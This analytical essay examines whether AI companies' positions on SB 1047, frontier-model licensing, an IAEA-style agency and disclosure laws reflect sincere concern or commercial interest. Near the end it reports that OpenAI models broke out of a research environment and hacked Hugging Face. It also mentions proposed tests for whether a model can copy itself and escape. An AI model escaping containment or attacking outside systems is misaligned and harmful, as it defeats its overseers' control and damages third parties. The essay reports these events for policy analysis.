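odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (probability under sincere fear ÷ probability under self-interest)

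For the liability law, the ratio is 60 ÷ 10, or 6, and odds of 6 to 1 equal a probability of 86%. For the research funding, it is 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.14. A sceptic who started at 20% would reach 60% after the request for liability, but only 22% after the call for research. The request for liability is much stronger evidence because its ratio is higher, even though a sincere company was less likely to make it than to call for research.

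In this calculation, fear and self-interest are competing explanations, although most companies probably act from both. The result will also be wrong if someone counts the same evidence repeatedly. Five letters in which one lobbying team makes the same request provide little more evidence than one letter.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on SB 1047

SB 1047 is a good case for these tests because it had a real chance of becoming law. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. On 15 August its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, cut it back to win more votes. Six days later, a week before the Assembly's vote, OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about the bill, drawing different conclusions from the same danger.

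OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of safe frontier models but argued that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are national security matters, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. He also warned that "a patchwork of state laws" would weaken the United States against China, and that engineers would leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to enforcement by state bodies, but he proposed no amendments and disputed none of the precautions.

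Kwon had a point about expertise, but the federal measures he offered as an alternative were poorly suited to the danger. Biden's executive order made developers share information. The three bills in Congress that OpenAI endorsed would have supported a federal testing institute, shared computing for researchers, and AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have made a developer take precautions against a catastrophe. The order was also vulnerable to repeal. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that the Republican Party had promised in July to repeal it, and Trump did so the following January. Kwon's warning about departures was also weak, because the California bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters.

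A company that wanted a single set of rules would have written almost exactly this letter. A company with sincere fears could have written it too, if it trusted Congress to act soon. Suppose the chance of such a letter was 30% under sincere fear and 80% under self-interest. An observer who began 50% confident that the fear was sincere should then drop to 27%, which is a real change but far from proof. OpenAI continued to prefer federal rules after Trump had revoked the order, and its 2026 blueprint asked Congress to override the state laws. This consistency is weak evidence either way, because a company would have done the same whether it sincerely believed the federal government was the right regulator or merely wanted one set of rules.

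Anthropic (2024) answered the federal argument in its letter to Governor Newsom. It agreed that national security might in theory be a matter for the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away, and suggested that California could borrow the federal testing institute's guidance. The two companies therefore disagreed partly about what Congress would do, and Anthropic's forecast was better, since Congress had still not passed a law of this kind by December 2026.

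Anthropic's support was nevertheless guarded. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that the company was not certain. A month earlier, in a letter dated 23 July and headed "Support If Amended", Anthropic (2024) had refused to support the bill as it stood. It wanted the bill changed so that the state would not judge the content of safety plans before any harm had occurred, and it wanted to drop the new agency that would have overseen them. Developers would instead have to publish a plan and be honest about it. If a catastrophe followed and a poor plan had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

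The request for shared liability is the best evidence of sincerity in either letter. The California Chamber of Commerce, speaking for a coalition of trade associations, demanded the opposite, that liability rest with the user who intended the harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). A company that mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits would have sided with the Chamber. Anthropic instead argued that an AI system differs from a laptop because its maker can train it to refuse to help a terrorist.

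The concession burdened Anthropic less than it appears to, though. Anthropic described its proposal as mostly a clarification of existing law. A developer would be liable only if its plan fell short of best practice, and Anthropic had been the first company to adopt such a plan. It told legislators that following its own plan was "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a model costing more than $100 million. The rule would also have been harder on competitors such as Meta, which could not supervise the models they gave away. Anthropic could therefore also have made this request to help its reputation and burden rivals. A ratio between 2 and 3 seems fair, well below the 6 in the invented example.

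In other respects, the danger explains the July letter less well. Anthropic feared mass casualties, and liability is a weak deterrent against harm on that scale. Anthropic answered that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own plan was less than a year old, and applying it to a single product had exposed many ambiguities, so it argued that a state agency could easily write the wrong rules. That is a serious argument against detailed regulation, but a weaker one against letting a regulator reject a plainly inadequate plan.

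Several smaller requests had little to do with catastrophe. Anthropic asked the legislature to:

- remove a rule that would have made developers publish uniform prices for access to their models
- exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm
- take contractors out of the whistleblower protections
- give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

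Anthropic gave a reason for each item on the list. For instance, it said a 72-hour reporting deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident, and California adopted a 15-day deadline in SB 53 a year later. Even so, an observer who assumed commercial motives would have expected every item. The military exclusion would have suited any company hoping to sell to the Pentagon, although Anthropic said its reason was that foreign and defence policy belongs to the federal government.

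Wiener said his August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He dropped the new agency and the criminal penalty for perjury. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but could still ask a court for an order to prevent harm. Anthropic judged the result about halfway between the original bill and its own version. In July it had promised support only if legislators accepted every change it asked for, so a moderate letter after they accepted only some of them was consistent with that position.

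Anthropic's later conduct is harder to judge. In August 2024 Amodei wrote that disclosure alone might let companies publish "very weak" safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so the law should add stronger incentives such as liability. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, although the bill relied mainly on disclosure. Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill and the federal government had turned against regulation, so Anthropic may have taken the best law available. Its support for Illinois's audits in 2026 suggests that it had not given up on stricter checks.

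### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Musk

Google registered as "Oppose Unless Amended". The Markup reported its claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Google had a commercial reason to object that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked, because it rents out computing power. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut the training down. These duties are well suited to the danger, since someone training a dangerous model in secret would need to get computing power somewhere.

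The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta, had registered outright opposition to the bill by June. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of trade groups told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. So Google was on record as open to amendments while its trade association was trying to defeat the bill. This is only weak evidence of what Google wanted in private, because an association has many members to satisfy.

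Meta registered its position on SB 1047 as "Concerns", the mildest label any critic used. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times that Meta agreed with Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on open-source AI, models that anyone can download and modify. He called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta had argued that developers would stop sharing models for fear of being held responsible for every use. Wiener addressed part of this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models that a developer still controls. He could not remove the rest, because someone worried about misuse would want the law to cover models that their makers can't take back.

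Either wanting the freedom to release its models or honestly doubting the danger would have led Meta to this position. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, publicly rejected the bill as a threat to open-source AI. When a company doubts that a catastrophe is likely and also makes money by ignoring the possibility, we can infer very little about its motives from its opposition.

Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position and would prefer a federal law. Its partner OpenAI had already expressed that preference and gone further, so Microsoft could stay neutral without much harm to either company.

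Critics of the bill often argued that start-ups would struggle with the cost of compliance. But the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them. Start-ups that built on free models from companies like Meta had a better case, since they would lose out if those companies stopped releasing the models.

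Fortune (2024) described a suspicion that regulation would serve a few large developers at the expense of competition, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Assembly that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players". If the large companies had mainly wanted that advantage, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed the bill. All three objected, so they must have considered any advantage over smaller rivals small compared with the costs.

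Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought the main cost was liability, which he called "alien to tech". He was not neutral, but the penalties were large enough to make his view plausible. In the June version, a first violation could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on the model, excluding labour, and later ones up to 30%. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to liability "regardless of culpability". By then Wiener had already replaced the original standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", as Kohler noted, and judging whether a developer took reasonable care involves judging its culpability.

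Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, quotes him as calling it "a tough call" and saying that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. The endorsement was a personal post rather than a formal letter from xAI, but the bill would probably have covered xAI, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, so Musk was accepting some burden on his own company. The bill would also have burdened OpenAI, a competitor that was well ahead of xAI and that he was suing for the second time. His endorsement is moderately good evidence that he feared the dangers of AI, partly because he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. It would be better evidence if xAI had been ahead of OpenAI.

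Comparing the companies suggests that fear of AI's dangers doesn't fully explain their positions. In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Google opposed it unless amended, and Anthropic gave it guarded approval. Their businesses explain part of the difference, above all Google's sale of computing power and Anthropic's reputation for caution. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both San Francisco developers that kept their best models closed, and the bill would have placed much the same duties on each. Their leaders' judgement about Congress, as well as commercial interest, probably explains part of the difference between those two.

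A company's position can also be compared with its employees' views. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that around 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill. They knew the same technology as their employers but had less to lose from lawsuits or a delayed release. However, they chose to sign, and their companies have many thousands of workers, so the statement shows only that some well-informed insiders thought the danger justified the law. The bill would have protected employees who reported such dangers to the state. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about that protection in their long letters to legislators, whereas Anthropic openly asked to narrow it.

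## An international agency and licences for the most powerful AI

On 16 May 2023, Altman suggested to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might require licences to develop and release AI models above some level of capability. This was much stricter than SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed fifteen months later. Six days after the hearing, he and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI has since moved away from licences, but in 2026 it returned to the idea of an international body.

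### What Altman and OpenAI proposed in 2023

Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records Altman's fullest answer, which he gave when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do as king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. He would also write safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and have independent experts audit the results.

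He was less definite about who would need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the computing power that goes into a model, though the government would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. That would track the danger more closely, but developers can estimate computing power before training a model, while they discover most of its abilities only afterwards, when it is too late to require a licence to develop it.

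In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of OpenAI's founders discussed systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. They did not suggest a rate or a way to measure it. They also thought the world would eventually need an international authority over every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed their models, and set security requirements.

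Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, individual countries could then make them law, and the international agency would come later. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits.

### The argument and its premises

Altman and his co-founders did not set out their reasoning formally, but it amounts to this:

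1. Superintelligence could arrive within ten years.
2. It might threaten humanity's existence.
3. Nobody can realistically stop its development.
4. Building it takes so much computing power that inspectors could find the projects.
5. Governments should therefore inspect and restrict those projects, and spare smaller ones.

The ten-year forecast looks stronger now than when OpenAI made it. The company called it only "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, thought AGI was not close and mentioned 50 years as a possibility. In September 2026, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, reported in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company's agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people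 several days, but that AI was not yet improving itself without human help. The argument doesn't depend on an exact date, because countries would need years to negotiate an agency, so even a modest chance of superintelligence by 2033 was a reason to start.

The founders said the danger was existential but did not describe how it would come about. Altman was even vaguer before the Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have meant jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Senators could hardly tell from his answers which harm a licence was supposed to prevent.

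His suggested tests were more informative, because they pointed to engineered pathogens and to a model escaping its developer. Either danger could justify inspections even if extinction is unlikely, since the loss would be so great. But inspectors can only test a model against a safety standard if someone knows what makes a model safe, and OpenAI admitted that making superintelligence safe was "an open research question". Marcus's partial solution was an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, in which the developer has to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. An agency that couldn't tell whether a model was safe could then refuse permission.

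OpenAI argued against stopping development because the potential benefits were enormous, the cost was falling every year and the number of developers was growing quickly. It said a ban would need "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that inspectors could find the large projects, since a government could use the same information to halt them. And if falling costs would make a ban unworkable, they would eventually make inspection unworkable too.

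OpenAI could reply that a permanent ban has to stop every project for ever, while inspections only have to work as long as the dangerous projects are also the biggest, and that developers would cooperate more readily with inspectors who usually let them continue. This is a good defence of inspections, but it implies that a temporary halt to the largest projects would be about as easy to enforce as inspections. The premise was also convenient for a company that wanted to build superintelligence, and OpenAI no longer holds it so firmly. Lehane called for international agreement on when development "should slow or stop".

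Altman's case for detection rested on the small supply of competitive chips and on American power over the companies that make them. OpenAI added that inspectors could track energy use. A data centre that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide, but the threshold presents a problem. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year (an invented rate). A model that takes 10^26 operations today, the threshold in the state laws, would after *n* years take

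10^26 ÷ 2^*n*

operations. After five years that is about 3 × 10^24, and a fixed threshold would miss it. The agency could lower the threshold to match, but would then start to catch the universities and start-ups that OpenAI wanted to spare. In the long run, no threshold can both cover every dangerous project and leave small developers alone.

Inspections might still give people time to prepare. According to Lehane, Brockman has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which people can use frontier AI to strengthen important systems before dangerous capabilities spread. An agency that kept the leading projects safe for five years could be worth having even if it could not keep them safe for twenty.

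The conclusion holds only for dangers that appear first in the largest models. Altman conceded to Senator Peter Welch that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model", and said smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules. A model that helps someone make a known pathogen might fall well below a threshold meant for superintelligence. Even legislators who accepted every premise would need other laws against misuse.

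### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The IAEA has more than 170 member countries and helps ensure they keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Its inspectors compare a country's nuclear material with its records, take samples, and install cameras and seals. They can't shut down a reactor or license one, which is the job of national regulators. If the agency finds a breach, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. The treaty recognises the same five as nuclear-armed states and doesn't require them to open their weapons programmes to inspectors.

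OpenAI was therefore asking for an agency much stronger than the IAEA, one that could restrict deployment directly. An agency with only the IAEA's powers could report that an American or Chinese developer had broken the rules, but it would then depend on that developer's own government to act, because the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, can both veto action by the UN Security Council. Senator Lindsey Graham told Altman that no scheme would work without China. Altman replied that the agency did not have to be a world organisation, as long as its controls had global effect.

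Quartz judged the IAEA's record mixed. North Korea joined in 1974, left in 1994, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2019 the agency's head said it was struggling to keep up with inspections because its budget had been cut and nuclear technology was becoming easier to get. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them. Inspections are probably part of the reason, along with alliances and the threat of sanctions.

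Nuclear material is easier to monitor than AI. Stolen uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original, then run the copy on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. A bomb also takes roughly as much uranium as it did decades ago, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but no instrument can distinguish a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons, and the same model may do both.

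Supporters of inspection can answer part of this by treating the chips, rather than the models, like uranium. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and inspectors can count them. Inspectors could also watch for large training runs and then require strong security for the finished model. OpenAI included security requirements among the powers it proposed. This would do little about a model that its developer had already published.

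The IAEA deals with governments, whereas private companies build frontier AI and would not want foreign inspectors to see their trade secrets. This difference seems the easiest to overcome. Private companies also run nuclear power stations, and their governments make them admit inspectors. A government may even find it easier to open a company's data centre to inspectors than its own weapons laboratory, at least until its armed forces come to depend on the company's AI.

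### The charge that licences would shut out competitors

Senator Josh Hawley told the witnesses that agencies usually "get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue its developers. Marcus warned of rules that only keep out small companies that can't afford to comply. Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, thought the companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientists.

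IBM's Christina Montgomery told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was needed and that Congress should build on existing regulators, though she accepted that some AI tools might need a licence. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, instead of the technology itself. Such rules would not address a model that became dangerous in its developer's own data centre before anyone used it.

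Altman answered the fear of capture by pointing to the threshold below which developers would not need a licence. "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," he told Welch, and the government should avoid burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. This is a fair answer for a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, and which may also be OpenAI's customer. It helps a developer just below the threshold much less, because that developer would need a licence as soon as it began to compete with OpenAI. The tests it faced might also reflect the leading companies' advice, since Altman offered during the hearing to send senators a list of dangerous capabilities to test for and to recommend people who could run the scheme.

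Licences would have been risky for OpenAI as well. It was ahead of its competitors in May 2023, so its next major model would probably have been among the first to need one. Altman agreed with Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. He also told Senator Cory Booker that having few frontier developers had benefits as well as dangers, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. This is true, but OpenAI was one of those developers and had an interest in regulators believing it.

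None of this is strong evidence of OpenAI's motives, because Congress had no licensing bill close to passing and Altman risked little by supporting the idea. The EU's AI Act was much closer to becoming law, and OpenAI lobbied that year to reduce the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Two pieces of testimony count slightly in Altman's favour. He testified that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and Marcus, who sat next to him and had criticised the company earlier in the hearing, said Altman was obviously sincere about his fears.

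Microsoft went further than OpenAI on 25 May 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, called for a new agency to license both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Licensing data centres fits the argument about detection well, since inspectors could look for large training runs there and check the security of finished models. Microsoft was also one of the few companies that could easily have met the requirements, which would have been harder for smaller cloud companies.

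### From licences to "disastrous"

Two years later, Altman and Smith both argued against requiring approval before release. On 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman and three other executives how harmful it would be if the United States copied Europe and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman said it "would be disastrous", according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Smith agreed and warned that pre-approval requirements would slow innovation. Fortune (2025) called Altman's testimony "worlds away" from what he had said in 2023.

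Cruz's question was loaded, because someone can oppose a heavy-handed process and still want a narrow one. The EU's AI Act also doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. Senator Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough, and Altman said no. But Altman did not tell Cruz that he had once proposed a licence, or that he still wanted one for the most dangerous models. Asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

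Altman told Schatz he was cautious because he had learned more about how the world works and had become more afraid that regulation would go too far. He also thought the American lead over China was small. In 2023 he had already named slowing American industry as one of the dangers of a licensing agency, but he now gave that concern more weight. Meanwhile, AI had become more capable, which by his earlier reasoning strengthened the case for licences, and Trump had replaced Biden as president.

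The timing suggests that Altman was trying to please the new officials. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* guessed that he was doing his best "to represent his business and fit in with the vibes", which is probably most of the explanation. But OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 suggests that the company had begun to resist binding rules while Biden was still president. By then it also had more revenue to lose from a delayed release.

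### The return of the international body

Altman revived the comparison with the IAEA at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and that a similar organisation could coordinate the work, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). Brookings noted in its account of the summit that the Trump administration rejected binding international rules and new international bodies for AI. This time, then, Altman was proposing something Washington opposed, though that opposition also made it unlikely that OpenAI would soon have to admit inspectors.

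In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow AI development, The Decoder reported. A month later, Altman proposed a milder version in the Financial Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted an American-led forum to set standards, analyse risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

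That last element resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises countries help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. It gives governments a reason to join that the 2023 proposal lacked. It would also bring customers to American AI companies, including OpenAI. American leadership would make the forum easier for Washington to accept, but would give China less reason to submit to it, and a body that could not inspect Chinese developers would leave much of the danger unchecked.

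Altman took his case for common standards to the UN Security Council in September. The following month he described to employees three ways the industry might develop superintelligence safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, lists them as a regulator like the IAEA, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman leaned towards the regulator and opposed relying on a single company. He also said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind competitors such as Anthropic while it waited for an agreement.

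This leak is better evidence of Altman's views than a speech, because he was talking to his own staff, though he may have expected the remarks to become public. It suggests he favours an international regulator. His refusal to let competitors get ahead in the meantime is harder to interpret, because someone who feared a race would doubt that dropping out alone would make anyone safer, and someone who wanted to win it would say the same thing.

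OpenAI has not revived the idea of a domestic licence in the same way. In September 2026 Lehane asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessments and incident reports, all limited to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, but not for a licence. Under OpenAI's 2026 policy agenda, such a law would also preempt state laws on the same risks. Congress could pass a licensing law without waiting for China, and it would restrict OpenAI much sooner than a treaty could.

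The idea of limiting how fast capabilities grow has also come back. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

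## Requiring companies to disclose their safety practices

A licensing agency has to decide which tests a model must pass. Anthropic argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough to write such tests into law, so governments should first make companies publish what they were doing about the danger. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring this. By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that disclosure was no longer enough.

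### The argument from uncertainty

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the fullest version of the argument, and explains why he had moved past it. By his account, Anthropic could already see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, or might act on its own in ways that threatened humanity. But it could not tell what form these dangers would take, how best to test for them or which safeguards would work. He argued that a detailed law written then could easily have created pointless work while missing the worst dangers. If companies instead had to publish their safety procedures and test results, and report serious incidents, legislators could watch the dangers emerge and write narrow laws against them.

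Amodei drew his evidence that early rules focus on the wrong things from Anthropic's own safety policy. When a company gives itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, he wrote, the ones that matter little may take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can revise its own list more easily than a legislature can amend a law. The 95% figure is only illustrative, and it comes from a company that would have had to obey the rules. Still, few people outside the companies had tried to apply such a policy to a real model.

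Anthropic had held part of this view since at least June 2023, when it told the US Commerce Department that disclosure could help officials and researchers see where existing tests fell short (Anthropic, 2023). In 2024, it also wanted incentives to make companies' plans effective, as its letters on SB 1047 showed. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published that October, urged governments to act within eighteen months and to find a way to verify what companies published. It suggested, for example, that a regulator could set a standard every plan had to meet. Nine months later, Anthropic proposed a law without such incentives.

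### The July 2025 framework

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out rules that a state, Congress or an international body could adopt. They would apply only to the largest developers. As examples of a threshold, Anthropic suggested about $100 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. A developer above the threshold would have to:

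- write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks, including CBRN harms and harm from misaligned models
- publish the framework on its website, with sensitive details removed, and certify that it is following it
- publish a system card with each new model, summarising how it tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it added.

Lying about compliance would be illegal, which would give the state a clear offence to punish and allow existing whistleblower laws to protect employees who exposed the lie. This rule would not help an employee who thought the company was honestly following a dangerously weak plan, because the company would not be breaking the rule.

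Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would decide what their safety plans contained. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because testing methods go out of date within months. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the proposal with eight laws, bills and codes and rated it one of the two lightest. The proposal was also the only one of the nine without measures to protect models from theft, which CSIS found surprising. Uncertainty about the danger doesn't explain the omission well, since Anthropic's own safety policy already had security requirements.

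Cyberattacks were also missing from the dangers that every plan had to cover, although Anthropic had warned about them in October 2024. Within a year, they had become its main evidence for stricter laws. Anthropic could fairly say that the omission shows how easily an early list goes wrong. But a disclosure law also has to list the dangers that reluctant companies must report on, so it can miss one just as a detailed safety rule can.

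### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 turned most of these ideas into law. KQED reported that in September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill. It went further than Anthropic's proposal by requiring developers to report incidents and to give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Anthropic said that the bill's threshold for computing power might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. Anthropic did not ask for outside checks on what companies publish. In July 2025, according to CSIS, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but the final text only requires them to disclose whether they used one.

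Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act at first. When the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that some of its key definitions were too broad or unclear and that it "represents a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. He also objected to its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and to possible multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that it covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing power for a final training run, and that financial firms already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Bores was more convincing about small companies, because a company that can spend $100 million on one training run isn't small, and a month later Anthropic itself suggested covering developers with $100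 million in revenue.

That December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill after getting legislators to rewrite it based on California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislators won back some stricter provisions. Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic changed its position after the bill was rewritten, but it also accepted the 72-hour deadline that Clark had criticised. Amodei's later statement that Anthropic helped to pass RAISE is generous to the company, because it leaves out Anthropic's criticism of the version that first passed the legislature.

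Amodei also counts Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported. That label understates what the law does, because its outside auditors can find out whether a company follows its plan, which readers of the plan usually can't.

### Whether disclosure restrains a careless developer

A careless developer can obey a disclosure law by publishing a weak plan and following it. If the state can punish a company for breaking its own plan, the company has a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The deadlines seem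 to have made companies write more, but it's much harder to tell whether they made companies more careful.

Publication helps outsiders catch a company breaking its commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. A year earlier this would have been a complaint about a broken promise, but SB 53 made it an alleged violation of state law. The allegation comes from a critic and is not a court finding.

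The laws have a weaker record of producing evidence about new dangers. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Legislators trying to understand loss of control would want to know about such an event, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover it. OpenAI later described publicly how it had paused some training and tightened its controls, but a law that depends on companies volunteering such information adds little to what they would have done anyway.

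Employees could fill some of these gaps, since they can see whether a company's published account is true. But late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

Anthropic's best reply is that a law stops companies from quietly dropping their promises. It soon tested this claim itself when, on 24 February 2026, with SB 53 in force, it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that if it paused alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that an escape clause had always made the promise conditional on what competitors did. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised a public risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked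 the change at first, but decided that candour was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other developers would copy the retreat without the extra reporting.

Anthropic publicly abandoned the commitment, which was part of its voluntary policy. Moving it into the company's SB 53 framework would not have made it permanent, because developers write those frameworks themselves and can revise them. The law can therefore reveal that a company has dropped a commitment, but it leaves the public to decide whether to punish the company for doing so.

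### Who pays and who is exempt

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The bill therefore required little new of Anthropic, so the endorsement is weak evidence of the company's motives. But asking for stricter rules might have achieved nothing, since CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law.

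In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). A week later, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that Anthropic's customers included tens of thousands of start-ups. When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei said Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, Kahn reported.

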